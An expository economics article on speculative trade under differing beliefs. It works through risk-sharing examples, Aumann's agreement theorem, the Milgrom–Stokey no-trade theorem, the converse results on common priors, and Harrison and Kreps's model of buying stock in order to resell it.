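# Speculative trade between people who disagree: how differing posteriors make bets attractive, and how bets differ from risk sharing

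## Beliefs, insurance and gains from trade under uncertainty

Speculative trade is trade that people accept only because they assign different probabilities to the same events. It differs from insurance, in which people trade to reduce their risk, and from ordinary exchange, in which each side gets something it prefers to what it gives up. Economists study speculative trade because standard theory predicts surprisingly little of it, and because it is unclear whether the people involved are better off when it does occur.

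In an example from *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014), Ann and Bill have one dollar each. Ann thinks the probability that oil will cost more than 100 dollars a barrel in a year is 2/3, and Bill thinks it is 1/3. Both care only about how much money they will have on average. They agree that Ann will get both dollars if the price is above 100 dollars and Bill will get both otherwise. Each values the bet at 2/3 of two dollars, or about 1.33 dollars, which is more than the safe dollar they had before, so both want it.

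Ann and Bill value their sides of the bet at about 2.67 dollars in total, but there are only two dollars to divide. Neither had a stake in the oil price before the bet. Under any single probability q of expensive oil, Ann's side is worth 2q dollars and Bill's is worth 2 − 2q, so one person's expected gain equals the other's expected loss.

Gilboa and his co-authors compare this with a trade in fruit. Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Alice would give two bananas for an apple, and Bob would give two apples for a banana, so she trades her banana for his apple. The equations are the same as for Ann and Bill, with strength of taste in place of probability. But Alice and Bob can both be right about what they like, whereas the probability of an event cannot be both 2/3 and 1/3.

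Disagreement of this kind need not come from private knowledge. In an example from *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025), two traders each hold 5 units whatever happens. They receive the same public information (information that everyone receives and knows everyone else has received) but form different probabilities, and both prefer a speculative trade to their safe holdings. Understanding why this is odd requires the standard account of beliefs, risk and what makes a trade beneficial.

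### Beliefs and how news changes them

A state is a complete description of how an uncertain matter turns out, and exactly one state occurs. For Ann and Bill, two states are enough, one in which oil is above 100 dollars and one in which it is at or below 100 dollars. A person's prior is the probability they give each state before some news arrives, and their posterior is the probability they give each state afterwards.

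When the news is that some event has occurred, Bayes' rule turns prior probabilities into posterior ones in two steps, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls zeroing and rescaling. The first step sets the probability of every state that the news rules out to zero. The second multiplies the probabilities of the remaining states by the same factor, so that they add up to 1.

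Suppose Ann assigns prior probabilities to three states: 1/2 to oil above 100 dollars, 1/4 to oil between 50 and 100, and 1/4 to oil below 50. She then learns that the price will not fall below 50. Her probability for the third state drops to zero, and she divides each of the other two by their sum, 3/4. Her posterior is 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so she still thinks the first state is twice as likely as the second.

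This procedure does not determine which prior Ann should start from. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the laws of probability. Objective Bayesians add further requirements, such as spreading probability evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. If Bill started with 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the same news would change his probabilities to 1/3, 2/3 and 0, and he and Ann would be ready to bet. If they had started with the same prior, they would have reached the same posterior, because the prior and the event together determine the posterior under Bayes' rule.

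### Utility and the dislike of risk

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when the state is unknown. Each outcome has a utility, a number measuring how much the person values it, and the expected utility of a choice is the average of these numbers weighted by probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who thinks rain has probability 0.6. Taking an umbrella gives her utility 5 in either state. Leaving it at home gives 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not, for an expected utility of 4, so she should take the umbrella.

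For money the formula is U = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts the person gets in the two states, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities, and u turns an amount into a utility. Ann and Bill look only at average money, so they are risk neutral, which means u is a straight line for them. Most people are more cautious. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that an extra ducat is worth less to a person the richer they already are. Paying 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 might be sensible for a rich man but not for a pauper.

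A person is risk averse if they always prefer receiving the average of a gamble for certain to taking the gamble itself. Wolitzky's MIT lecture *Attitudes toward Risk* gives the theorem that connects this to Bernoulli's idea. A person who maximises expected utility is risk averse exactly when their utility function u is concave, meaning that its graph bends downwards as the amount grows. For example, if u(x) = √x, an even chance of 8 or 2 has expected utility ½√8 + ½√2, or about 2.12, while receiving the average of 5 for certain gives √5, or about 2.24. The gamble is worth the same to this person as a sure 4.5, its certainty equivalent, so they would give up half a unit, on average, to avoid the risk.

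### An insurance example

Suppose two such people, A and B, hold ten units of a good between them in each of two states. A holds 8 units in state 1 and 2 in state 2, written (8, 2), and B holds (2, 8). Both have square-root utility and accept that the states are equally likely. They agree that A will give B 3 units if state 1 occurs and B will give A 3 units if state 2 occurs.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Average amount | Expected utility |
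|---|---|---|---|---|
| A before | 8 | 2 | 5 | 2.12 |
| B before | 2 | 8 | 5 | 2.12 |
| Each after | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.24 |

The agreement changes neither person's average nor the pair's total, but it makes both better off by removing a risk that both disliked. The even split is only one possible deal. Both would benefit from any arrangement that gives each a sure amount above 4.5, so A's sure amount could be anywhere between 4.5 and 5.5, depending on how they bargain.

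An allocation specifies what each person gets in each state, with the amounts adding up to what is available. Echenique and Pourbabaee (2024), in *Individual and Collective Welfare in Risk Sharing with Many States*, use the word interchangeably with "risk-sharing agreement". Full insurance is an allocation that gives each person the same amount in every state, though one person may get more than another. Aggregate uncertainty is variation across states in the total available to the group. A and B face none because their total is always 10, even though each began with a lot of individual uncertainty.

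One allocation Pareto dominates another if everyone likes it at least as well and someone likes it strictly better, each judging by their own beliefs and utility. An allocation is Pareto efficient if no available allocation dominates it. Gilboa and his co-authors use a slightly stricter notion, called an improvement, which requires everyone affected by the change to strictly prefer it, because they doubt that an indifferent person would bother to trade. The move from (8, 2) and (2, 8) to (5, 5) for each person meets both definitions.

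### The box diagram

Economists usually picture such a situation in an Edgeworth box, which here is a square ten units wide and ten high. A point's distance from the left edge is A's amount in state 1, and its distance from the bottom is A's amount in state 2. B gets the rest, so B's amounts are the distances from the right edge and the top. Each point in the square is therefore a complete allocation. The example starts at a point toward the lower right, where A has 8 units in state 1 and 2 in state 2, and B has 2 in state 1 and 8 in state 2.

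The diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right contains every allocation in which A gets the same amount in both states. Because the box is square, B does too, so the diagonal is the set of full-insurance allocations. With aggregate uncertainty the box would be an oblong. The HET Website's *Equilibrium with State-Contingent Markets* points out that each person would then have a separate line of certainty, parallel to the other's. No allocation could then fully insure both people.

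An indifference curve joins points that a person ranks equally. Risk aversion makes A's curves bow towards A's corner and B's towards B's corner. One curve for each person runs through the starting point (8, 2), and the two curves enclose a lens-shaped area. Every point inside the lens is better for both people than the starting point, and the lens contains the part of the diagonal between 4.5 and 5.5. An allocation inside the box is efficient when the two curves through it touch without crossing, because they then leave no lens to move into.

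The steepness of an indifference curve is the rate at which a person would give up units in state 2 for a little more in state 1. That rate is p₁u′(x₁) / [p₂u′(x₂)], where u′ is marginal utility, the value of a small extra amount. On the diagonal, x₁ equals x₂, so the marginal utilities cancel, leaving p₁/p₂. A fully insured person's willingness to trade small amounts between states therefore depends only on their beliefs, whatever their attitude to risk.

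### Why shared beliefs lead to full insurance

Suppose A and B hold the same beliefs. In *General Equilibrium under Uncertainty*, a set of lecture slides, Oyama (2025) derives the efficient allocations from the condition that the two rates of exchange be equal. The probabilities are the same on both sides, so they drop out, and what remains is

u′_A(x₁) / u′_A(x₂) = u′_B(10 − x₁) / u′_B(10 − x₂),

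where x₁ and x₂ are A's amounts. If A had more in state 1 than in state 2, the left side would be below 1, since marginal utility falls as the amount rises. B would have less in state 1 than in state 2, so the right side would be above 1. The reverse case fails in the same way. The two sides can be equal only if x₁ = x₂, and so the efficient allocations are exactly those on the diagonal.

The result holds for any number of people and states. If somebody's amount varies across states, we can instead give each person the average of what they would have received, computed with the shared probabilities. These averages add up to the fixed total, so the new allocation is available. Everyone whose amount varied is strictly better off because they are risk averse, and nobody else is affected. The original allocation was therefore not efficient.

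It remains to show that every full-insurance allocation is efficient. Suppose some other allocation dominated it. A risk-averse person accepts a risky position in place of a sure amount only if its average is at least as large, and anyone who strictly gains must have a larger average. The group's averages would then add up to more than the total, which is impossible. Strzalecki and Werner (2011), in *Efficient Allocations under Ambiguity*, call this the well-known result that no aggregate risk implies no individual risk. They also express it in terms of betting, saying that people with the same beliefs are unwilling to bet against each other.

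Much of the theory of speculative trade starts by assuming that the total is the same in every state, because a varying total gives people a reason to bear risk even when they agree. If there were 20 units in state 1 and 10 in state 2, somebody would have to bear the difference, and risk-averse people with identical beliefs would each hold more in state 1. (A risk-neutral member of the group could take on all of the variation and leave the others safe.) A risky position would then not by itself show that someone was betting.

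### What disagreement does to the diagonal

Suppose A and B both hold (5, 5), but A thinks state 1 has probability 0.6 and B thinks it has probability 0.4. For a little more in state 1, A would give up as much as 1.5 times that amount in state 2. B would give up a little in state 1 for as little as two thirds of that amount in state 2. A one-for-one swap lies between these rates. If they exchange one unit, A holds (6, 4) and B holds (4, 6), and each person's expected utility, calculated with their own beliefs, rises from about 2.24 to about 2.27. Everywhere on the diagonal the two rates depend only on beliefs, so they differ by the same amount at every point except the corners, where one person owns everything and the other has nothing to trade. No interior point of the diagonal is therefore efficient when beliefs differ.

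Wolitzky shows that a risk-averse person buys full cover when the price per unit equals the probability of the loss, and less when the price is higher. If two people disagree about the probability, no price can equal both their estimates, so at least one of them will choose to bear some risk.

When people disagree, the efficient allocations lie on a curve to one side of the diagonal, and each person has more in the state to which they give a higher probability than the other person does. The HET Website gives an example with one unit in each state, where one person ends with (3/4, 1/4) and the other with (1/4, 3/4). Two people with logarithmic utility would choose these amounts if each gave probability 3/4 to their own favoured state and a unit cost the same in both states. Risk aversion limits how much people bet. Ann and Bill were risk neutral, so they staked everything they had.

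Billot, Chateauneuf and colleagues (1999), in *Sharing Beliefs*, pointed out that if any difference in probabilities is enough to make people bet, it is hard to explain why there is relatively little betting. They instead let a person hold a set of probabilities and judge each position by the least favourable one. Full insurance is then efficient exactly when everyone's sets have at least one member in common. For example, someone who puts the chance of rain between 0.4 and 0.6 will not leave a safe position to bet with someone who puts it between 0.5 and 0.7, even though their opinions differ.

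Later work extended the link between betting and beliefs to other kinds of preference. In *Subjective Beliefs and ex ante Trade*, Rigotti, Shannon and Strzalecki (2008) proved for a broad class of preferences that, without aggregate uncertainty, full insurance is efficient if and only if people share a subjective belief. The result does not require people to be risk averse everywhere. In *Risk Sharing in the Small and in the Large*, Ghirardato and Siniscalchi (2018) required only that a fully insured person strictly prefer staying insured to taking a gamble with the same average. In one of their examples, a person would willingly take on more risk at the starting point, yet every efficient allocation still fully insures everyone.

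People who agree on probabilities may still bet with each other if one of them distorts those probabilities when choosing. *Betting Under Common Beliefs* (Beissner, Boonen and Ghossoub, 2026) adds one such person to a group of expected-utility maximisers with no aggregate uncertainty. Everyone agrees on the probabilities, but this person gives extreme gains and losses more weight than their probabilities warrant. Efficient allocations can then give that person something like a lottery ticket, which pays a flat amount over a range of cases and larger amounts in the best ones, while the others take the opposite side. The rule that betting away from full insurance requires different beliefs therefore holds under expected utility theory and closely related theories, but not under every theory of choice under risk.

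## The no-trade theorem and what it assumes

People who share beliefs do not bet against each other, but people who start with the same beliefs often learn different things. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, begin with a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season. Even if everyone had the same prior, the trader's probabilities will now usually differ from those of people who have not seen the report. Under fairly standard assumptions, the two sides still will not bet on the harvest, because each learns something from the other's willingness to bet.

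### Aumann's agreement theorem

The argument starts from Aumann's (1976) proof, in *Agreeing to Disagree*, that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. For example, two people who tell each other their probabilities, and trust each other, have common knowledge of those probabilities.

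Suppose two people think every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. Each tosses it once in private, and one gets heads and the other tails. Their probabilities for heads on the next toss are then 2/3 and 1/3, the same as Ann's and Bill's for expensive oil. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Working this out is harder if neither knows how many tosses the other made, because three heads in four tosses also leads to 2/3. Each may then give more weight to their own tosses. But they can keep announcing and revising their probabilities, and Aumann's theorem implies that this continues until the numbers match.

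Aumann represented each person's information by a partition of the states into cells. When a state occurs, the person learns which cell it is in and nothing more. Person 1 knows that an event has occurred if the event contains the whole of person 1's cell. Person 1 knows that person 2 knows it if the event contains all of person 2's cells that overlap person 1's cell. Each further "knows that" adds another link to this chain of overlapping cells. Let R be the set of all states that such a chain can reach from the actual state. An event is common knowledge exactly when it contains R.

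In the proof, R is a union of person 1's cells and also a union of person 2's cells. If it is common knowledge that person 1's probability for an event E is q₁, then person 1 has that probability in each of their cells C inside R, so P(E and C) = q₁P(C). Summing over these cells gives P(E and R) = q₁P(R). The same steps for person 2 give P(E and R) = q₂P(R). Both people use the same prior P and the same set R, so q₁ = q₂. Aumann published this "with some diffidence" because he thought it mathematically trivial once one had the right framework.

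Knowing each other's probabilities is not enough to make the two people agree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, a, b, c and d, in which both people assess the probability that a or d occurs. Person 1 learns either {a, b} or {c, d}, and person 2 learns either {a, b, c} or {d}. If a occurs, person 1's probability is 1/2 and person 2's is 1/3, and each knows the other's probability. But person 2 cannot rule out c, and in c person 1 would not know whether person 2's probability was 1/3 or 1. If person 2 announced 1/3, that would publicly rule out d. If person 1 then repeated 1/2, that would rule out c, because in c person 1 would now say 0. Person 2 would then move to 1/2, and they would agree.

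The game theorist John Harsanyi argued that people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs, in other words, that everyone should have the same prior. Aumann pointed out that his own theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly. He did not think the evidence conclusive, because they might suspect each other of systematic errors of judgement.

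### How a willing partner changes a bet

Milgrom and Stokey applied similar reasoning to trade. In their example, put in terms of Ann and Bill, Bill pays Ann a dollar if oil ends up above 100 dollars, and she pays him a dollar otherwise. Both are risk neutral. There is also a signal with a value from 1 to 5, about which each of them learns something. They have the same prior, which gives these probabilities to each combination of signal and oil price:

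| Signal | Oil above 100 | Oil at or below 100 | Ann learns | Bill learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the signal is 3. Ann learns that it is 3 or 4, so her probability of expensive oil is 0.20/0.30, or 2/3. Bill learns that it is 2 or 3, so his is 1/3. If each considers only their own information, both accept the bet. Ann learns nothing more from Bill's acceptance if he reasons this way, because he would accept whether the signal was 3 or 4.

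But suppose each of them reasons about how the other reasons. If the signal were 1, Bill would know it and refuse, since Ann would then win four times out of five. So if Ann learned "1 or 2" and Bill accepted, the signal would have to be 2, and she would lose three times out of four. She should refuse whenever she learns "1 or 2". By the same argument, Bill should refuse whenever he learns "4 or 5". Ann has actually learned "3 or 4", and she can now tell that Bill will accept only if the signal is 3, in which case the odds are even. If both are even slightly risk averse, they will turn the bet down.

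The economist Milton Harris called the general result the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

### The theorem and its proof

In Milgrom and Stokey's model, a state has two parts, θ and x. The first, θ, is payoff-relevant, meaning that it can affect what people own or how much they value it. The second, x, is a signal that has no such effect but may be informative about θ. Beliefs are concordant if everyone agrees on p(x | θ), the probability of each signal in each payoff-relevant state.

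The theorem assumes that everyone is risk averse or risk neutral, that beliefs are concordant, and that the starting allocation is Pareto efficient, under people's prior beliefs, among allocations that depend only on θ. Each person then receives private information and updates by Bayes' rule. If it is now common knowledge that a trade depending only on θ is feasible and that everyone likes it at least as well as not trading, then everyone is indifferent between the two. If everyone is strictly risk averse, the trade must be zero.

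To prove this, suppose instead that it is common knowledge that everyone finds the trade acceptable, and that somebody strictly gains. Let R be the set of reachable states, as in Aumann's proof. Before receiving any information, people could have agreed to trade if the state turned out to be in R and to do nothing otherwise. For each person, R consists of whole cells, and the person doesn't expect to lose in any of them. If we average over the cells, weighting each by its prior probability, we find that nobody expects to lose from the plan and at least one person expects to gain.

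This plan may depend on the signal, because R may. We can remove that dependence by giving each person, in each payoff-relevant state, the average of what the plan would give them across signals. Everyone uses the same p(x | θ), so these averages still add up to what is available. Nobody prefers risk, so the averaging makes nobody worse off. The resulting trade depends only on θ and would have Pareto dominated the starting allocation before anyone learned anything, which is impossible because that allocation was efficient. With strict risk aversion, we can also rule out trades that leave everyone indifferent, because each person would prefer half of such a trade to all or none of it.

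### What each premise does

An efficient starting point removes the ordinary reasons for trade. If A holds (8, 2) and B holds (2, 8), they have good reason to trade whether or not either has private information. Milgrom and Stokey consider people who have already traded in a complete set of markets, so they have no further reason to trade for insurance and could only be hoping for a favourable bet.

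If news reveals the state before A and B have insured each other, the one with 8 units has no reason to share, so each person's expected utility, calculated before the news, stays at 2.12 instead of rising to 2.24. Galanis (2021), in *Speculative trade and the value of public information*, credits Jack Hirshleifer with the observation that public information can make everyone worse off by destroying opportunities for mutual insurance.

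Risk aversion ensures that people do not want side bets on the signal. Someone who enjoyed risk might bet on a coin toss even with a partner who agreed about the odds. Milgrom and Stokey add that risk-averse people may also want side bets if they cannot trade directly on every payoff-relevant state, because a bet on the signal may partly replace the insurance they want.

The proof uses Bayesian updating to link a person's preferences before and after the news. A trade that is acceptable in every cell of R must also be acceptable beforehand, because the prior expectation is a weighted average of the expectations in the cells. Galanis asked how much of this link is necessary if people do not maximise expected utility. Suppose that before the news a person would rather keep their position than move any part of the way towards some alternative, and that the position and the alternative differ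 only if a certain event occurs. Galanis requires that the person still weakly prefer their position after learning that the event has occurred. There is no speculative trade if everyone meets this condition, but it can occur if even one person violates it.

The averages in the proof add up because beliefs are assumed to be concordant. If people disagreed about p(x | θ), each would compute a different average for the same plan, and the total might exceed what is available. In the lecture slides *Trade and Information*, Morris describes concordance as an "agreed interpretation of signals".

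Common knowledge is a strong requirement, since each person must know something, know that the others know it, and so on without end. When Ann and Bill go only by their own information, each knows that the other will accept the bet, but this is not common knowledge, so they trade. Milgrom and Stokey justify the premise of common knowledge by assuming rational expectations, under which people draw every inference they can from prices and each other's behaviour, and know that others do the same.

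Milgrom and Stokey pointed out that if nobody can profit from private information, it is unclear why anyone would pay to gather it or how it would come to affect prices. They thought that only a model of how prices form could settle these questions, and noted that their theorem would apply to any such model with rational expectations.

### Different priors but the same reading of the news

A common prior guarantees concordant beliefs, because everyone then derives p(x | θ) from the same distribution. But beliefs can be concordant without a common prior, since two doctors may disagree about how common a disease is and still agree on the false positive and false negative rates of a test for it.

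Suppose A gives state 1 a prior probability of 0.6 and B gives it 0.4. They have ten units between them in each state and, this time, logarithmic utility. One efficient allocation gives A six units in state 1 and four in state 2, and gives B the rest. If each started with five units in both states, they must have made a speculative trade to reach it. They then see a positive test result, which both believe has probability 0.8 in state 1 and 0.4 in state 2.

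| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of state 1 before the test | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Probability of state 1 after the test | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Units in state 2 worth one more in state 1, before | 1 | 1 |
| Units in state 2 worth one more in state 1, after | 2 | 2 |

They still disagree about state 1, but neither wants to trade again. A positive result is twice as likely in state 1 as in state 2, so it doubles both people's rates of exchange, which were already equal. Concordance therefore prevents new trade once people have traded on their different priors. If there is no aggregate uncertainty, a common prior also rules out the earlier speculative trade, because the efficient allocations are then the fully insured ones.

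The relative price of units in state 1 also doubles. Milgrom and Stokey proved that when prices fully reveal the news in this way, the change in relative prices depends only on the news, not on people's tastes, holdings or priors. Someone who knew nothing about A and B could therefore learn from the change how strongly the test favoured state 1.

### When everyone receives the same news

If all the information is public, nobody has to infer anything from anybody else's willingness to trade, and the argument is much simpler. For two states, Bayes' rule can be written as

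p(state 1 | x) / p(state 2 | x) = [p(state 1) / p(state 2)] × [p(x | state 1) / p(x | state 2)].

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the signal x favours state 1 over state 2. Two people with the same prior and the same likelihoods have the same numbers on the right-hand side, so they have the same posterior.

Suppose A and B are risk averse, both hold (5, 5), and both give each state a prior probability of 1/2. They see the result of the same test as before. A positive result raises their probability of state 1 to 2/3, and a negative result lowers it to 1/4. They agree after either result, so if one expects to gain from a bet, the other expects to lose, and both stay at (5, 5). Full insurance is efficient whenever people share beliefs, so it remains efficient after any public signal, for any number of people and states.

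Milgrom and Stokey also consider people who start with different priors and have already traded to an efficient allocation. If their utility functions are concave and differentiable, a public signal leads to no further trade exactly when everyone assigns it the same likelihood ratio for every pair of payoff-relevant states. This is because the signal multiplies each person's rate of exchange between two states by their likelihood ratio for those states. For example, if B thought a positive result equally likely in both states, B's rate would stay the same while A's doubled, and they would want to trade.

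This condition is slightly weaker than concordance. It allows A to expect the test to be inconclusive 40 per cent of the time and B 70 per cent, as long as they agree on how strongly each result favours one state over the other. They could have bet beforehand on whether the test would be conclusive, but not once they know the result.

### From the absence of bets to a common prior

The theorems so far make assumptions about priors and conclude that there will be no trade. Several economists have proved a converse, which starts from posteriors. Hellman and Pintér (2024), in *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade*, explain why it makes sense to start there. One of their examples has five states, and player 1 learns either that the state is 1, 2 or 3 or that it is 4 or 5. If player 1's prior is 1/5 for every state, the posterior is 1/3 for each of states 1, 2 and 3 after the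 first piece of news, and 1/2 for each of states 4 and 5 after the second. A prior of 1/6 for each of the first three states and 1/4 for each of the last two gives the same posteriors, and so the same behaviour after the news. Betting at that stage therefore depends on whether everyone's posteriors could have come from one prior, even if they did not.

Samet (1998), in *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets*, proved the converse geometrically. He pointed out that the priors that could have produced a person's posteriors are exactly the weighted averages of those posteriors, with the prior probabilities of the cells as weights. These priors form a convex set, meaning a set that contains every point between any two of its members. A common prior exists if some prior belongs to every person's set.

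If two people's sets of possible priors do not overlap, a flat surface can separate them. This means there is a number f(ω) for each state ω such that the average of f is positive under every possible prior for person 1 and negative under every possible prior for person 2. If person 2 pays person 1 the amount f(ω) in state ω, where a negative amount means that person 1 pays, both expect to gain, whatever they learn. If the sets did overlap, no such bet could exist, because the average of f under a shared prior would have to be both positive and negative. Two people therefore have a bet from which both always expect to gain exactly when they have no common prior. Samet extended the proof to any number of people.

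Hellman and Pintér give an example with four states. Player 1 learns {1, 2} or {3, 4} and considers the two states in each cell equally likely. Player 2 learns {1, 4} or {2, 3}, considers states 1 and 4 equally likely, but is certain of state 2 after learning {2, 3}. No common prior exists, because it would have to give all four states the same probability and also give state 3 a probability of zero. Both players therefore expect to gain from a bet in which player 1 receives 2, −1, 4 and −3 from player 2 in states 1 to 4. Player 1 expects to gain 1/2 in either cell, while player 2 expects to gain 1/2 after learning {1, 4} and 1 after learning {2, 3}. If player 2 considered states 2 and 3 equally likely, the uniform distribution would be a common prior and no such bet would be possible.

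When there is only one piece of news and everyone receives it, each person's set contains a single posterior, 2/3 for Ann and 1/3 for Bill. Both want to bet at any odds between the two. The converse assumes risk neutrality, but fully insured people with smooth utility functions would also accept such a bet if the stakes were small enough, because their utility is almost linear over small payments.

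Morris (2020) recounts the history of this result in *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*. He first proved it in his 1991 doctoral thesis with Farkas' lemma, a theorem about when a set of linear inequalities has a solution. In that proof, the common prior's probabilities are the shadow prices on the requirement that payments balance in every state. Morris writes that he "foolishly" attached little importance to the result, and he published it in the appendix of *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information* (Morris 1994). The body of that article is about traders with different priors and gives necessary and sufficient conditions on their beliefs for no trade, including a converse to Milgrom and Stokey's theorem. Nau and McCardle had implicitly reached the same equivalence in 1990, and Feinberg proved it independently in his 1996 thesis.

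In *Characterizing common priors in the form of posteriors*, Feinberg (2000) extended the converse to infinitely many states under a compactness condition, and gave an example showing that the condition is necessary. In *Charges and Bets*, Hellman and Pintér removed the condition by allowing a wider class of priors, whose probabilities need to add up only across finitely many events.

The link between priors and bets is also fairly robust to small departures from a common prior. In *Almost Common Priors*, Hellman defines δ as the distance from people's beliefs to the nearest case with a common prior. He proves that it can never be common knowledge that everyone expects to gain δ times the largest payment in the bet. So people whose posteriors could almost have come from a common prior can agree only on bets from which at least one of them expects to gain little compared with the stakes.

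### Three notions of a common prior

Hellman and Pintér noticed that these authors used "common prior" in more than one sense. Their 2024 paper distinguishes three notions and matches each to a kind of trade. The definitions use a common certainty component, which is a set of states such that, whenever one of them occurs, everyone is certain that the state is in the set.

| Notion | What it requires | Trade that exists exactly when it fails |
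|---|---|---|
| Common prior | One distribution is a possible prior for everyone | Agreeable: everyone expects to gain in every state |
| Universal common prior | It also gives positive probability to every common certainty component | Weakly agreeable: in some state, everyone is commonly certain that all expect to gain |
| Strong common prior | It also gives positive probability to every cell of every person | Acceptable: nobody ever expects to lose, and someone in some state expects to gain |

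Samet and Feinberg used the weakest notion of a common prior, and Morris used the strongest. A strong common prior is always universal, but a common prior need not be strong or universal.

A common prior may not rule out bets after every possible piece of public news. That requires a universal common prior, which in this setting means that people agree after each piece of news. In one of Hellman and Pintér's examples, both players learn whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. After {1, 2}, they agree that the two states are equally likely. After {3, 4}, player 1 still considers the two states equally likely, but player 2 is certain of state 3. A common prior exists, with probability 1/2 on each of states 1 and 2, but only because it gives {3, 4} probability zero. If {3, 4} occurs, both players will want a bet in which player 1 pays one unit in state 3 and receives two in state 4.

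A strong common prior also rules out trades that only one side expects to gain from. In another example, Anne sometimes learns that the state is 2 or 3, while Bob gives both states a probability of zero whatever he learns. Bob can promise Anne one unit in either state because he is sure he will never have to pay. He expects no gain, so whether they trade depends on whether he accepts trades he is indifferent to.

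## How different priors and different readings of news bring trade back

People can trade on their disagreements only if at least one premise of the no-trade theorem fails. They may start from different priors, disagree about what a signal means, or update in a way that conflicts with their earlier plans. In Milgrom and Stokey's model, a complete state includes the signal, so people who read a signal differently also have different priors. But people who disagree only about the probabilities of the payoff-relevant states have a reason to trade before any news arrives, while people who disagree about what a signal means also have a reason to trade after seeing it.

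### Buying in order to resell

A and B, who gave state 1 probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, traded once and then had no reason to trade again. In *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*, Harrison and Kreps (1978) showed how disagreement can keep a market active indefinitely. Their investors all have the same economic information but draw different conclusions from it. They are risk neutral and cannot sell short, that is, sell borrowed shares to profit from a fall in price. Each group of like-minded investors has enough money to buy all the stock, so the group that values it most owns all of it and the price equals that group's valuation.

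In their example, the stock pays a dividend of 0 or 1 each period, and a unit received next period is worth 0.75 today. Two groups agree that the latest dividend is the only useful guide to the next one, but they disagree about what it indicates.

| Latest dividend | Chance that the next is 1: group 1 | Chance that the next is 1: group 2 | Value if held forever: group 1 | Value if held forever: group 2 | Price |
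|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1.33 | 1.45 | 1.85 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1.22 | 1.91 | 2.08 |

If buyers had to keep the stock forever, group 2 would pay more for it than group 1 whatever the latest dividend. It would pay 1.45 after a dividend of 0 and 1.91 after a dividend of 1. If the stock traded at those prices, a member of group 1 could buy it after a dividend of 0, hold it until it paid a dividend of 1, and then sell it to group 2 for 1.91. Group 1 values this plan at 0.6 × 2.91, or about 1.75, where the factor of 0.6 accounts for the wait, so the price after a dividend of 0 must be at least 1.75. Group 2 can now expect to sell for at least that much when the dividend falls back to 0, which makes the stock worth about 2.03 to it after a dividend of 1. This higher resale price in turn raises what group 1 will pay.

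This process settles down when both prices already allow for the chance to resell. If p₀ and p₁ are the prices after dividends of 0 and 1, then

p₀ = 0.75 × [½p₀ + ½(1 + p₁)] and p₁ = 0.75 × [¼p₀ + ¾(1 + p₁)].

The solution is p₀ = 24/13 and p₁ = 27/13. Group 1 owns the stock after a dividend of 0 and group 2 owns it after a dividend of 1, so it changes hands whenever the dividend changes. Both prices are higher than anyone would pay if they had to keep the stock forever. Harrison and Kreps call behaviour speculative when the right to resell makes people willing to pay this premium. Group 1 thinks a dividend of 1 is a bad sign for the next period, but it knows that group 2 will see it as a good sign.

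The ban on short sales keeps the example manageable, because without it two risk-neutral groups with unlimited money would want to make infinitely large bets. Harrison and Kreps believed that speculation would also occur without the ban, though less visibly. Risk-averse investors would then take larger positions until their aversion to risk made their "marginal beliefs" identical, much as A and B trade until their rates of exchange are equal. The model also assumes that everyone correctly foresees the price in every contingency, which they called a heroic assumption, and that neither group ever doubts its own probabilities.

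In *Speculative Investor Behavior and Learning* (1996), Stephen Morris modeled traders who gradually learn the true distribution of dividends but who each expect a chance to resell before everyone has finished learning. Small differences in priors can then produce large speculative premiums. Morris used this result to help explain a puzzle about the pricing of newly listed shares.

Repeated trade in these models also depends on missing markets. Harrison and Kreps noted that investors would be content with their initial positions if they could buy and sell a claim on every contingency. The reason comes from the proof of the no-trade theorem. A trade that everyone later found attractive would already have been attractive as a plan, and people can judge the plan by their own priors, whether or not these match.

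Gizatulina and Hellman (2019), in *No trade and yes trade theorems for heterogeneous priors*, argue that economists have widely misunderstood this point. They prove that the classical theorem holds under different priors as long as rationality is common knowledge, and that speculative trade becomes acceptable to both sides if at least one thinks there is even a slight chance that the other is irrational. The classical theorem assumes that the starting allocation is efficient, however, so it does not rule out Ann and Bill's first bet.

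### Whether rational people can have different priors

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists accept that people have their own utilities but not that they have their own probabilities. Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory derives both from one person's preferences among uncertain prospects, and nothing in the derivation makes two people's probabilities agree. Like Aumann, Morris saw that the agreement theorem could be used to argue against its own premise, the common prior assumption. He concluded more firmly than Aumann that, because people who seem rational disagree in public all the time, an assumption that rules this out will miss important features of the world.

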